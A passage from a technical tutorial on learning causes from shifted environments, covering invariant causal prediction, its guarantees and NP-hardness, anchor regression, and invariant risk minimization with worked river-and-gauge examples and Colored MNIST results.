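The 95% guarantee also doesn't mean that a particular non-empty output is 95% likely to be correct. If the environments do not differ at all, the empty set is invariant, so ICP returns it at least 95% of the time. The guarantee would still hold if every non-empty output were wrong.

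The guarantee also requires S* to be invariant, which it may not be if engineers dredge the river between two seasons, or if a hidden variable affects both the upstream rain gauge and the river. Often every subset then fails the test and the output is empty, which is uninformative but not wrong. It is worse if S* fails but another set passes. Peters and colleagues show that even then, under further assumptions, the output will with high probability contain only direct or indirect causes of the response, not its effects.

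They also describe ways to relax the assumption. If at most V environments act on the response, the analyst can accept a set of variables that is invariant in all but V environments, without knowing which ones to leave out. For some kinds of hidden variable, the analyst can test only whether some choice of coefficients gives residuals with the same distribution in every environment. The guarantee still holds, but ordinary regression no longer finds the coefficients, so each test takes much more computation.

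An empty output can therefore mean either that the surviving sets have nothing in common or that no set survived. When no set survives, Li and Goeman, unlike Peters and colleagues, report every candidate as a cause, since no surviving set excludes any of them. If the assumptions hold, both conventions are safe, because rejecting every set requires rejecting S*. But in practice, if every set is rejected, it is more likely that the assumptions have failed, and then Li and Goeman's convention would list the gauge as a cause of the river. It seems better to return nothing and report that every set was rejected.

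### Getting more out of the same tests

ICP often finds few causes even when its assumptions hold. Li and Goeman simulated a response with eight causes among ten candidates, using 11 environments with 50 observations each. With the weakest interventions and α = 0.05, ICP found an average of 1.37 of the eight causes. In *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026) ran ICP on a standard data set of 11 signalling molecules in human immune cells under 14 perturbations. ICP selected no variables at any significance level from 0.001 to 0.1.

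One reason is that correlated variables can stand in for each other. If {X₁} and {X₃} both survive, their intersection is empty, but it would be a waste to conclude nothing. Since S* is probably one of the surviving sets, at least one of X₁ and X₃ is probably a cause. Li and Goeman generalize this. For any group R of variables, count how many members of R each surviving set contains, and take the smallest count:

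t(R) = the minimum of |R ∩ S| over all surviving sets S

With probability at least 1 − α, every group R contains at least t(R) causes. The proof is the same as for ICP. If S* survives, the minimum cannot exceed the number of causes in R. In the simulation just described, the lower bound on the number of causes among the ten candidates averaged 3.24.

For the high-school data, the same calculation shows with 90% confidence that at least five of the 13 candidates are causes. It also shows that at least three of these four are causes: test score, a father without a degree, low family income, and belonging to an ethnic group other than African American or Hispanic. Li and Goeman suspect that the ethnic category is only a proxy for other social and economic factors. If so, the other three would all have to be causes.

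These bounds keep everything ICP reports and need no further assumptions, so they are generally worth computing. They do not help if the test does not reject the empty set, as with environments A and C, because t(R) is then 0 for every group.

Li and Goeman also offer a weaker guarantee, which limits the expected proportion of false causes in the output instead of the probability that it contains any. The weaker guarantee often produces longer lists of causes, but it can produce shorter ones when interventions are weak and α is small. On the high-school data, it added only the doubtful ethnic category.

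### The cost of the search

The number of subsets to test grows exponentially with the number of candidate variables. Peters and colleagues suggest starting with the smallest subsets and stopping as soon as the subsets that pass the test have no variable in common, but this saves time only when the output is empty. Zhang and colleagues left ICP out of a simulation with 14 candidates because running it was intractable.

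With p candidates, assuming that there are at most s causes reduces the number of subsets to test to roughly pˢ. Screening the candidates first by regression weakens the guarantee from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, provided the screening keeps all the causes with probability at least 1 − α.

There is probably no fast algorithm that finds invariant sets of variables in every case. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified problem with two environments, linear models and exactly known variances and covariances, as if data were unlimited. The task is only to decide whether some set of variables has a best linear predictor that is nonzero and the same in both environments. The paper proves that this is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time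 algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists expect that this is impossible, but the question, known as P versus NP, is still open.

The proof translates a known hard problem, 3SAT, into a search for an invariant set. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The three variables in a clause can take eight combinations of values, and seven of them satisfy the clause. For a formula with k clauses, Gu and colleagues create one predictor for each clause's seven satisfying combinations, 7k in total, plus one extra predictor.

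In the first environment, the predictors are uncorrelated and every predictor has a best coefficient of 1, whichever set it belongs to. In the second environment, two of the 7k predictors are correlated only if they stand for contradictory choices, such as setting a to true in one clause and to false in another, or settling the same clause in two ways. A set that contains a contradictory pair has different best coefficients in the second environment, so it is not invariant. The numbers for the extra predictor are chosen so that an invariant set must contain it and exactly k of the others, one for each clause. An invariant set therefore exists if and only if some assignment satisfies the formula.

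Each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one invariant set, so Gu and colleagues can show that the problem stays hard (in a slightly weaker sense that allows randomized algorithms) even when there is only one invariant set to find. The difficulty therefore does not come from having too many answers or from a lack of identifiability. Even approximate answers are hard to find, since no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a relative error below d^(−ε) with d predictors, for any fixed ε > 0, unless P = NP.

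These results concern the worst case, so they do not rule out algorithms that are fast on problems with a helpful structure, or slow algorithms that are still faster than testing every subset.

### Invariance-guided regularization

Gu and colleagues propose a method of the first kind, invariance-guided regularization. It chooses coefficients β that minimize

average squared error on the pooled data + γ · Σⱼ wⱼ·|βⱼ|

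The weight wⱼ penalizes the use of a variable whose relation to the response is unstable. To compute it, one looks at every set of at most k variables that includes variable j, measures how much the set's best predictions vary between environments, and takes the smallest value. A variable that belongs to some invariant set of at most k variables therefore has a weight of 0. With k = 2, the number of sets to examine grows only with the square of the number of candidate variables.

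The analyst sets γ to balance predictive power against stability. In the river example with all three environments, γ = 0 gives ordinary pooled regression, with coefficients of 2/3 for rainfall and 1/3 for the gauge. As γ increases, the gauge's coefficient falls steadily to 0 and rainfall's rises to 1. An intermediate value may be best if the analyst expects the gauge to become somewhat less reliable but not to fail.

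A large γ gives exactly the causal coefficients only if two conditions hold. Every causal predictor must belong to an invariant set of at most k variables, and no invariant set may include a variable that improves prediction without being a cause, such as an effect of the response. Environments A and B violate the second condition because {X₁, X₂} is invariant in both. With k = 2, the gauge has a weight of 0, and the method gives rainfall and the gauge coefficients of 0.5 each, however large γ is. ICP gets this case right. With A and C, ICP returns nothing, while invariance-guided regularization with a large γ correctly keeps rainfall and drops the gauge. The methods differ because ICP keeps only the variables that all invariant sets share, while invariance-guided regularization in effect selects the invariant set that predicts best.

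Gu and colleagues tested the method on daily returns of 100 large American stocks. They trained it on two periods of 100 days and chose γ on a later period. They then measured how well it predicted two property companies' returns from the other stocks in four further periods. In the worst of the four, it explained on average 13% of the variation for one company and 5% for the other. For both companies, three of the four rival methods did worse than always predicting zero, and the fourth did worse for one company. This supports the claim that the method's predictions are robust, but it does not show that the method found causes, because the true causes are unknown.

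### A Bayesian alternative

Zhang and colleagues give up ICP's guarantee to find more causes. In their model, each variable either helps determine the response, with the same coefficient in every environment, or depends on the response, with a coefficient that may differ between environments. The method computes the probability of each assignment of these roles given the data. In the simulation that was too large for ICP, with two causes among 14 candidates and 50 observations per environment, a refined version found exactly the right set in 35% of runs with two environments, 90% with four and 95% with six. The simulated data followed the two-role structure that the method assumes, which probably improved its results.

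On the immune-cell data, where ICP selected nothing, the method selected causes for eight of the ten proteins and lipids that Zhang and colleagues examined. They compared these causes with a network that biologists have assembled from earlier research. The network contained 82% of the causes selected for the protein Erk but only 20% of those selected for the protein PKC.

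## Choosing shifts that reveal the causes

An environment helps identify the causes of a response only if it shifts the right variables. Shifts in the causes rule out sets of predictors that omit a cause, and shifts in the effects rule out sets that include an effect. Which variables the environments shift matters more than the number of environments. In some models, one extra environment that disturbs every variable except the response is enough to identify the causes.

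### Shifts in causes and shifts in effects

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, gives an exact description of the invariant sets. Like ICP, it assumes that no environment changes the response's mechanism. It adds two conditions:

- The parent condition: if a set omits any cause, the conditional distribution of the response given that set differs between at least two environments.
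- The descendant condition: the same is true of any set that contains a descendant of the response.

When both conditions hold, a set is invariant if and only if it contains every cause and no descendant. The causes are therefore the smallest invariant set, but usually not the only one. If rainfall drives both umbrella sales and the river, the set containing rainfall and umbrella sales is also invariant, because sales add no information about the river once we know the rainfall.

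The two conditions nearly restate the conclusion, so it matters when they hold. The parent condition holds if some environment shifts each cause's distribution given the other causes, and the shift does not cancel out before it reaches the response. This can fail in ordinary systems. For example, if a river stops rising once it spills over its banks, a season that keeps it at that level hides the influence of the level's other causes. The descendant condition holds if, for each descendant, some environment intervenes on a variable along a causal path from the response to that descendant.

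ICP needs only the parent condition. If every invariant set contains all the causes, the intersection of those sets is exactly the causes, even if some also contain effects. This is why ICP could identify rainfall from two seasons in which the gauge never changed. The descendant condition matters for methods that in effect select the invariant set that predicts best, such as invariance-guided regularization.

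Patel checked the description on eight simulated models, each with five environments and eight candidate variables, three of which were causes. With a sample size of 1,000, the test accepted the true set in every model, rejected every smaller set drawn from the causes, and accepted every set that added one harmless variable to the true set. But in two models it also accepted a smaller set that included a non-cause, so a procedure that returns the smallest accepted set would return the wrong one. With a sample size of 2,000, this happened in one model.

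A larger simulation, with 1,000 candidates and four causes, removed the parent condition in stages. Patel scored the output by its overlap with the true set (the number of variables in both divided by the number in either). When every new environment shifted every cause, intersecting the surviving sets gave an average overlap of 0.41. This fell to 0.15 when each cause shifted in only one environment and to 0.03 when no cause shifted. The average number of false causes stayed at or below 0.12 throughout, so the method missed more causes but still rarely included false ones. Each average comes from only eight runs, but the decline matches the theory's prediction.

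### One shift per variable, or one for all

Peters and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, ICP finds all the causes under any of three arrangements. The proofs assume linear models with normally distributed noise and no hidden variables, and each arrangement starts from one ordinary environment:

1. For every candidate, a further environment intervenes on that candidate alone. It either fixes the candidate at a value other than its mean or changes the mean or variance of its noise.
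2. One further environment multiplies the noise of every candidate by random factors that vary from observation to observation.
3. One further environment intervenes only on the youngest parent, which is a cause of the response that does not affect any of the other causes. This works if every other cause directly affects the youngest parent and no coefficients happen to cancel exactly.

The proof for the first arrangement is by contradiction. Suppose a wrong set passes the test. Its residual then contains an unexplained multiple of at least one candidate. Among these leftover candidates, pick one that does not affect any of the others, and consider the environment that fixes it at a value other than its mean. The other leftover terms stay the same, so the average residual changes and the set fails the test.

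The third arrangement needs the fewest shifts. Suppose rainfall (X₁) feeds the river (Y) both directly and through a tributary (X₃). X₃ equals X₁ plus noise, and Y equals X₁ + X₃ plus noise, where X₁ and both noise terms have variance 1. The tributary is the youngest parent. In one new environment, someone operates a sluice on the tributary erratically, which raises the variance of the tributary's noise to 4. In another, the rain becomes more variable instead.

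| Predictors of Y | Ordinary season | Erratic sluice | More variable rain (variance 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | residual variance 6 | residual variance 9 | residual variance 18 |
| X₁ | slope 2; residual variance 2 | slope 2; residual variance 5 | slope 2; residual variance 2 |
| X₃ | slope 1.5; residual variance 1.5 | slope 1.2; residual variance 1.8 | slope 1.8; residual variance 1.8 |
| X₁ and X₃ | slopes 1 and 1; residual variance 1 | slopes 1 and 1; residual variance 1 | slopes 1 and 1; residual variance 1 |

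Comparing the ordinary season with one in which the sluice is erratic leaves only {X₁, X₃}, so intervening on a single variable reveals both causes, even if the analyst doesn't know that anyone touched the sluice. Comparing the ordinary season with one in which rain is more variable leaves both {X₁, X₃} and {X₁}, so ICP returns only rainfall, the variable they share.

The requirement to fix variables away from their means comes from a counterexample. Two pipes, P and Q, feed a tank, and Q's flow drops by as much as P's rises:

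Q ← −P + noise

Y ← P + Q + noise

All quantities are deviations from their averages, and P and both noise terms have variance 1. In normal operation, P cancels out of the inflow Y, leaving the sum of the two noise terms, which has variance 2. If an engineer fixes P at 0, Q is pure noise and Y still has variance 2. If the engineer fixes Q at 0 instead, Y equals P plus noise, which also has variance 2. The inflow has the same distribution in all three environments, so the empty set passes the invariance test and ICP returns no causes, even though the engineer has intervened on each cause separately. Fixing Q at 3 rather than 0 would move the average inflow to 3 and rule out the empty set.

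This failure occurs only if Q exactly offsets P's changes. If Q offset only half of them, fixing P at 0 would lower the variance of the inflow from 2.25 to 2, and enough data would reveal the drop. Still, choosing a value far from the usual one takes little extra effort and makes the change easier to detect.

All three arrangements are sufficient but not necessary. Bühlmann notes that they are far from a complete account of when the causes are identifiable.

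### Counts for a whole causal graph

Other results count the environments needed to recover every arrow in a graph. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) considers an experimenter who can randomize variables, that is, set their values by chance. Randomizing a variable removes the arrows pointing into it and keeps the arrows pointing out of it. To settle how two variables are related, the experimenter needs one experiment that randomizes only one of them and a second that randomizes only the other or neither. Randomizing both together gives no information about the pair.

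If each experiment can randomize only one variable, N variables may require N − 1 experiments. If it can randomize any number, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough. In one efficient design, each variable gets a different binary number. The first experiment randomizes the variables whose first digit is 1, the second randomizes those whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for any two variables, some experiment randomizes one without the other. Eight variables take four experiments instead of seven, including a final one that randomizes nothing, and 1,000 variables take ten instead of 999. If at most eight of 64 variables can be randomized at a time, the number is 19, compared with 63 when only one can be randomized and 7 when there is no limit.

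These are worst-case counts, and they assume unlimited data, no feedback loops and no hidden common causes. With hidden common causes, Eberhardt and colleagues only conjecture that N single-variable experiments, or 2·log₂(N) multi-variable ones, are always enough.

One experiment is enough to find only the causes of one response if it randomizes every candidate independently, because it then tests all of them against the response at the same time. Randomizing also breaks any link between the candidates and hidden variables. But few people can control every candidate, so arrangements that tolerate uncontrolled shifts are useful.

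Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, need no control at all. They prove that one base environment and two others identify the whole graph, however many variables it has and whatever the shape of the relations. Take two variables, rainfall x and river level y, and let s be the river's own noise, worked out from x and y. Write p⁰ for a density in the base environment and pᵉ for the density in environment e. Then

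∂/∂y [log p⁰(x, y) − log pᵉ(x, y)] = (∂s/∂y) · d/ds [log p⁰(s) − log pᵉ(s)]

The factor ∂s/∂y depends only on the mechanism, which is the same in every environment, so dividing the expression for one new environment by the expression for the other cancels it. This leaves a function of s alone, which is independent of rainfall. The corresponding ratio for rainfall depends on both noise terms, so it is related to the river level. The variable whose ratio is independent of all the other variables must therefore come last in the causal order. The analyst removes it and repeats the procedure on the rest.

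The method makes demanding assumptions. It assumes that there are no hidden common causes or feedback, that the noise terms can be recovered from the data, and that every noise term shifts, including the response's own. ICP requires the response's noise to stay the same, so environments that suit one method can violate the assumptions of the other. In Montagna and Locatello's simulations, with 3,000 observations per environment, the error in the inferred order was about 0.1 with three variables and 0.3 with 20, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1. Four rival methods did no better than guessing, but they do not compare environments, and a single environment is not enough to determine the causal order in these data.

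### Choosing the next experiment

Shifting a variable unrelated to all the others reveals nothing new about the causes, and neither does shifting a cause already contained in every set that has stayed invariant so far. *Active Invariant Causal Prediction* (Gamella and Heinze-Deml, 2020) proves that the empty set stays invariant unless some environment intervenes upstream of the response, and that ICP returns no causes as long as the empty set is invariant. Barring exact coincidences, intervening directly on a cause guarantees that every invariant set contains that cause.

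The best experiments therefore intervene on causes, but the experimenter does not yet know which variables those are. In active ICP, the experimenter runs ICP after each experiment and uses the surviving sets to choose the next variable. Gamella and Heinze-Deml propose three rules for narrowing the choice:

- Intervene only on variables that have a nonzero coefficient when one regresses the response on all the candidates. In a linear model with ample data, these include every cause.
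- If an intervention on a variable leaves the distribution of the response unchanged, do not intervene on that variable again, because it is not upstream.
- Skip, for the moment, any variable that appears in fewer than half of the surviving sets. With unlimited data, every cause appears in at least half.

A rejected set stays rejected when new environments are added, so each round tests only the sets that haven't been rejected. To keep the overall error probability at α over T rounds, each round uses the stricter level α/T.

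Gamella and Heinze-Deml simulated 300 linear models of 12 variables with 10, 100 or 1,000 observations per experiment. The second rule worked well across sample sizes. The regression rule made fast progress early on, but if the regression missed a cause, the procedure kept repeating uninformative experiments. Adding the regression rule or the third rule to the second clearly helped only with larger samples. Choosing variables at random was slower at first but most robust when the number of experiments was unlimited. An experimenter who can run only a few experiments should probably use the second rule, and one who can run many should include some random choices.

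They also compared active ICP with ABCD, a Bayesian method. Each method received 1,000 ordinary observations and then 10 per intervention. ABCD found more of the causes in the first few rounds but often included false ones, and it did not converge on the right answer within 50 rounds. Active ICP often returned no causes at first, then approached the full set of causes while keeping its error guarantee.

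### When strong shifts break the test

Strong shifts make wrong sets easier to reject, but they can also make a test reject the right one. If one season always has 0 to 10 millimetres of rain a day and another always has 50 to 100, no amount of rain occurs in both. A test can then compare the river's response to the same rainfall only by assuming something about the shape of the relation, such as a straight line.

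Patel measured how often several tests that allow for nonlinear relations reject the true set of causes. Patel ran each test on 150 simulated data sets with five strongly shifted environments, at a nominal error rate of 0.05. One test fits a regression to the pooled data, groups observations with similar predicted values and compares the residuals across environments within each group. Its error rate was 0.493 when the true relation was linear. Observations with the same predicted value can have very different predictor values, so errors in the fitted regression can look like differences between environments.

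The generalised covariance measure did even worse, with an error rate of 1.000. It predicts both the response and the environment label from the candidate causes, then checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. It fails under strong shifts because they make the label almost certain given the causes.

Patel's preferred test uses a more flexible regression and groups observations by their predictor values. It then shuffles the environment labels within each group to see how large a difference would arise by chance. This lowered the error rate to between 0.060 and 0.087, depending on the shape of the relation. But the test detected an effect added to the true set only 28% of the time, compared with 86% for the same regression without the grouping. This weakness is tolerable in ICP, because a surviving set that contains all the causes does not shrink the intersection.

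An error rate of 0.493 lowers ICP's nominal 95% guarantee to about 51%. But simple tests can perform better than these results suggest. In the simulation with 1,000 candidates, ordinary linear ICP had an average overlap of 0.50 at the largest sample size, compared with 0.41 for the flexible version, and neither selected a false cause. Before relying on a test, an analyst can simulate data with known causes and shifts of similar strength, and count how often the test rejects the true set.

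### Splitting and pooling data

Splitting one data set into environments, as in the high-school example, is valid if the response does not affect the splitting variable, because the response is then independent of that variable given the response's causes. Peters and colleagues suggest choosing a variable that comes before the response in time. They expect the split to be more informative if that variable is not itself one of the causes.

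Splitting the data on an effect can produce a confident wrong answer. Suppose we split the river data into days with high gauge readings and days with low ones. The exact reading already tells us which group a day is in, so {gauge} passes the test, and so does {rainfall, gauge}. Rainfall alone fails, because on a day with little rain and a high reading, the river was probably higher than the rain would suggest. The empty set also fails. ICP therefore returns the gauge as the cause of the river's level.

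Splitting the data on the response itself is also invalid, though the mistake is easier to notice. For any given amount of rain, the river level is higher on the days selected for high water than on the other days. No choice of predictors removes this difference, so with enough data every set fails the invariance test.

Pooling, the reverse operation, merges environments. It gives each test more data and keeps the true set invariant, because the response has the same conditional distribution in each environment. But pooling can hide useful differences. For example, two environments that each combine a wet year and a dry year may look identical. With unlimited data, keeping environments separate never reduces the number of causes that ICP can identify. With small samples, the analyst can try several ways of pooling, but must use a stricter significance level to allow for the extra attempts.

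### Hidden causes and shifts in the response's mechanism

A hidden variable that affects the response does no harm if its distribution stays the same across environments and it is unrelated to the observed causes. If it also affects a direct cause, ICP can miss that cause. Suppose rain feeds the river only through the tributary, while unrecorded snowmelt feeds both the tributary and the river. Then {tributary} is not invariant between a wet and a dry season, because for the same tributary flow, more of the water comes from snowmelt in the dry season, and snowmelt also raises the river directly. Both {rainfall} and {rainfall, tributary} are invariant, so ICP returns rainfall, an indirect cause, and misses the tributary.

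Sufficiently rich shifts can solve this problem. Peters and colleagues consider an environment that adds independent random disturbances to all the candidates without changing the hidden variables. If the candidates' effects are linear, only the true coefficients give residuals with the same distribution in both environments. This holds even when hidden variables affect everything and the response feeds back into some of the candidates. As with splitting, the analyst must not define the environments by the hidden variable itself.

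A shift in the response's own mechanism, such as dredging the river, normally makes every set fail. A change in how people record a cause can do the same. If a new rain gauge reads 20% too high, the river responds to rain as before, but its relation to the recorded rainfall changes. Patel warns of the same error in simulations, where shifting the causes after generating the response destroys the invariance that the method is meant to detect. A useful check before testing is whether each environment changed the causes themselves or only their measurements.

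### Anchor regression

Full invariance is sometimes too strict. Every set may fail, or the analyst may expect future shifts to be moderate and not want to discard useful predictors. Anchor regression, which Bühlmann developed with Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and Peters, is a compromise for such cases. An anchor is a variable that causes shifts but is not itself affected by the other variables in the system, such as the season or a label for the environment. When the anchor is a label, the method chooses the coefficients that minimize

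average squared residual around each environment's mean + γ · average squared environment mean of the residuals

With γ = 1, this is ordinary regression on the pooled data. A larger γ penalizes predictions that are too high on average in one environment and too low in another.

Suppose warm air (H) brings rain and also melts snow, and nobody records it. Rainfall is X = A + H, where A is 1 in the wet season and −1 in the equally long dry season, and the river level is Y = X + H + noise. H and the noise have variance 1. If we predict Y by b·X, the quantity to minimize is

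(2 − b)² + 1 + γ·(1 − b)²

and the best coefficient is b = (2 + γ)/(1 + γ). Ordinary regression gives 1.5, and as γ grows, b approaches 1, the true effect of rain.

If the seasons become three times as extreme, so that A is 3 or −3, the average squared error is 3.5 with the ordinary coefficient and 2 with the causal one. With γ = 9, which gives b = 1.1, the error is 1.9, the lowest possible for a shift of this size. In the original seasons, the errors are 1.5 for the ordinary coefficient, 2 for the causal one and 1.82 for b = 1.1. Choosing γ therefore means guessing how large future shifts will be relative to those in the data, and squaring that ratio.

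Anchor regression also works when the anchor acts directly on the response, which ICP does not allow. If the season itself raised the river by 0.5·A, a large γ would give b = 1.5. This coefficient is no longer the effect of rain, but it still protects predictions against more extreme seasons. Bühlmann calls what such methods provide under weaker assumptions a "diluted form of causality". The protection covers only shifts in directions the anchors already produce. With environment labels as anchors, the method responds only to differences in averages, so it would not detect a gauge that became noisier without becoming biased.

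## Learning invariant features from raw inputs: invariant risk minimization

ICP needs a list of meaningful candidate variables, such as rainfall or a test score, but an image classifier starts from pixels. An MNIST digit has 784 of them, far too many to search through every subset. Even a much faster search would not help, because the same pixel can show grass in one photograph and part of a cow in the next, so no subset of pixels separates the animal from its background. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causal relations hold between the things in front of the camera, not between pixels.

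The same difficulty can arise with only two inputs. Suppose one instrument records rainfall plus the gauge reading, and another records rainfall minus the gauge reading. Both depend on the gauge, so selecting a subset of them cannot isolate rainfall, but averaging them does. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains a model to compute such useful features from its inputs.

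### The constrained problem

IRM splits a model into two parts. The representation Φ turns the raw input into features, and the final predictor w turns the features into a prediction. Let Rₑ(w∘Φ) be the model's average error, or risk, in environment e. IRM chooses Φ and w to

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ)

subject to: in every training environment e, no other final predictor on top of Φ has a lower risk than w

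Without the constraint, this is ERM. The constraint rules out any representation for which the best classifier differs between environments. A representation that encodes background colour violates it if green is stronger evidence for "cow" in one country than in another.

With squared error, the best final predictor is the average response for given values of the features, so the constraint requires this average to be the same in every environment, at least for feature values that occur in all of them. ICP requires the whole conditional distribution to be the same, so IRM allows changes in the spread of the response that ICP does not. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) gives a stricter version for classifiers. With cross-entropy loss and no restriction on w, the constraint means that once we know the features, knowing the environment does not change the distribution of the response.

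### Example 1

Arjovsky and colleagues introduce the method with a system that has the same graph as the river. Rainfall X₁ has variance σ², the water level Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and the gauge reading X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. There are two training environments, say a calm season with σ² = 10 and a stormy one with σ² = 20. With unlimited data, least squares gives these coefficients:

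| Predictors of Y | Calm season (σ² = 10) | Stormy season (σ² = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 1 | 1 |
| Gauge | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Rainfall and gauge | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

The regression on rainfall alone is the only one whose coefficients are the same in both seasons. ICP would still reject it, because the residual variance is 10 in one season and 20 in the other. ERM on the pooled data gives about 0.06·X₁ + 0.94·X₂, so it relies on the gauge, as in the earlier river example.

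The gauge's two coefficients are so close that a compromise such as 0.97 may look good enough. To see why IRM rejects it, note that a weight b on the gauge is optimal only if the prediction error is uncorrelated with the gauge reading, which means that E[X₂Y] − b·E[X₂²] = 0. With b = 0.97, the left side is

calm season: 20 − 0.97 × 21 = −0.37

stormy season: 40 − 0.97 × 41 = 0.23

The weight is too large for the calm season and too small for the stormy one. For rainfall with a weight of 1, the same calculation gives 10 − 10 = 0 and 20 − 20 = 0.

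### From the constraint to IRMv1

The constrained problem is hard to solve directly because checking a single representation requires finding the best final predictor in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty, weighted by λ, that measures how far the final predictor w is from optimal in each environment.

The squared distance between w and the environment's best final predictor works badly as a penalty. Suppose the representation outputs rainfall and c times the gauge reading, and w uses only the rainfall. When c = 0, the representation no longer includes the gauge and the penalty is 0. When c = 0.001, the best final predictor for the calm season multiplies the second feature by 909 to undo the shrinking, so the penalty is above 800,000. As training gradually reduced c, the penalty would grow without limit, then drop to 0 when c reached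 0.

It works better to measure how badly w violates the equations that an optimal w must satisfy, as in the calculation for b = 0.97. For a vector of features, the penalty is

‖E[ΦΦᵀ]·w − E[ΦY]‖²

In the same example, this equals 100c² in the calm season and 400c² in the stormy one, so it falls smoothly to 0 as the gauge disappears.

Training could make the new penalty vanish without making the model any more invariant. If we divide all the features by 100 and multiply w by 100, the predictions stay the same, but the penalty falls by a factor of 10,000. Fixing w prevents this. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) explain in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that we lose nothing by setting w = 1, because Φ can absorb any nonzero scalar w. Φ then outputs the prediction itself. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that for linear models a single fixed number is enough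 to check invariance.

For squared error, the penalty is now proportional to the square of a derivative, and one can compute that derivative for other losses too. This gives the practical version, IRMv1, which chooses Φ to minimize

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ·(d/dw Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The derivative shows whether multiplying every prediction in an environment by the same number, slightly above or below 1, would reduce the error there. For the predictor 0.97·X₂, it is 0.72 in the calm season and −0.45 in the stormy one, so slightly smaller predictions would reduce the error in the calm season and slightly larger ones would reduce it in the stormy season.

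In Example 1, we can find every linear predictor with zero penalty. For a prediction a·X₁ + b·X₂, the derivative is zero when

σ²·(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0

With one environment, the solutions form an ellipse. If the equation holds for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, then b must be 0 and a must be 0 or 1. The only candidates are therefore rainfall and a constant prediction of zero. The zero prediction has an average error of 30, twice that of rainfall, so the error term in the objective selects rainfall. Two environments are enough here, though models with more features may need many more.

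### The role of λ

With λ = 0, IRMv1 is the same as ERM. In Example 1, λ = 1,000 gives a predictor of about 0.92·X₁ + 0.24·X₂, which still relies noticeably on the gauge. With λ = 1,000,000, the gauge's weight is about 0.03. The weight falls slowly as λ grows because a small weight b reduces the error in proportion to b but adds a penalty proportional only to b⁴.

A very large λ also causes problems, because the penalty is not convex, so the result can depend on where training starts, and because predicting zero always satisfies the penalty. Requiring invariance can also make a simple model useless. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, Y = X² and X is normally distributed around 0, so the only invariant linear predictor is zero, even though X is the sole cause of Y. They suggest relying less on the penalty when the model is too simple for the task.

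### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on larger versions of Example 1, with ten causes and ten effects. Some versions added a hidden common cause or mixed the inputs so that no single input was a cause or an effect. IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and ICP in all eight versions, and its errors were usually orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP left out most of the variables, including causes.

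Their best-known experiment is Colored MNIST, an image task in which colour predicts the label better than shape does. They built it in three steps:

1. Label the digits 0–4 as 0 and the digits 5–9 as 1, then flip each label with probability 25%.
2. Choose a colour, red or green, that matches the final label except in a set share of cases. The colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.
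3. Colour the digit accordingly.

Someone who judged perfectly by shape would be right 75% of the time in every environment, while someone who judged by colour would be right 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

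ERM relied mainly on colour. IRM's accuracy came within about six percentage points of that of a model trained without colour, although IRM was not given the feature to ignore. This was an important demonstration in 2019, but the task is artificial and its only spurious feature is very easy to isolate. Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's creators, now describes the evidence that it improves on ERM as limited.

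When Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021) removed the label noise in *Fishr*, so that shape predicted the label perfectly, ERM's test accuracy rose to 91.8%, while IRM's was only 82.2%. ERM fails on the original task because colour predicts the label better than shape does in training, not simply because colour is easier to learn.

### What each variant holds equal

Later methods keep the form of IRMv1, an error term plus a penalty for differences between environments, but they penalize differences in other quantities. Example 1 shows how much this choice matters. The table lists the quantity each method would compare across environments if the model predicted from rainfall alone.

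| Method | Quantity held equal across environments | Value for rainfall in the two seasons |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | average response for given features | X₁ in both |
| V-REx | risk | 10 and 20 |
| Fishr | variance of the gradients | 400 and 1,600 |
| Feature matching | distribution of the features | variance 10 and 20 |

Only IRM accepts the causal predictor, rainfall, in this example. The example comes from "Invariant Risk Minimization", the paper that introduced IRM, and it favours the method because the noise in the response changes across environments. If the noise were constant, V-REx would accept rainfall too.

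V-REx comes from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020). It minimizes

Σₑ Rₑ + β · (variance of the risks across environments)

where β plays the part of λ. The idea is that if a model's error changes between the training environments, it will probably change even more in a more extreme one. This can require raising the error in the easiest environment, for example by giving up colour in Colored MNIST.

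Equal risk is a poor criterion when some environments are noisier than others. In Example 1, the only linear predictor with the same risk in both seasons is the gauge reading itself, with an error of 1 in each. With a large β, V-REx would therefore select the feature we want to avoid. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that V-REx did badly on tasks of this kind.

V-REx has an advantage over IRM when the mix of inputs also changes between environments, for instance when one contains mostly low digits and the other mostly high ones. It did better than IRM in three versions of Colored MNIST with such imbalances. To check that poor settings for IRM were not the reason, the experimenters tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance. At strong imbalance, IRM never beat chance. V-REx did so in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials in the three versions,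 so most settings still failed. In a test on a recommender system, *RMBRec* (2026) also found V-REx more stable than IRMv1.

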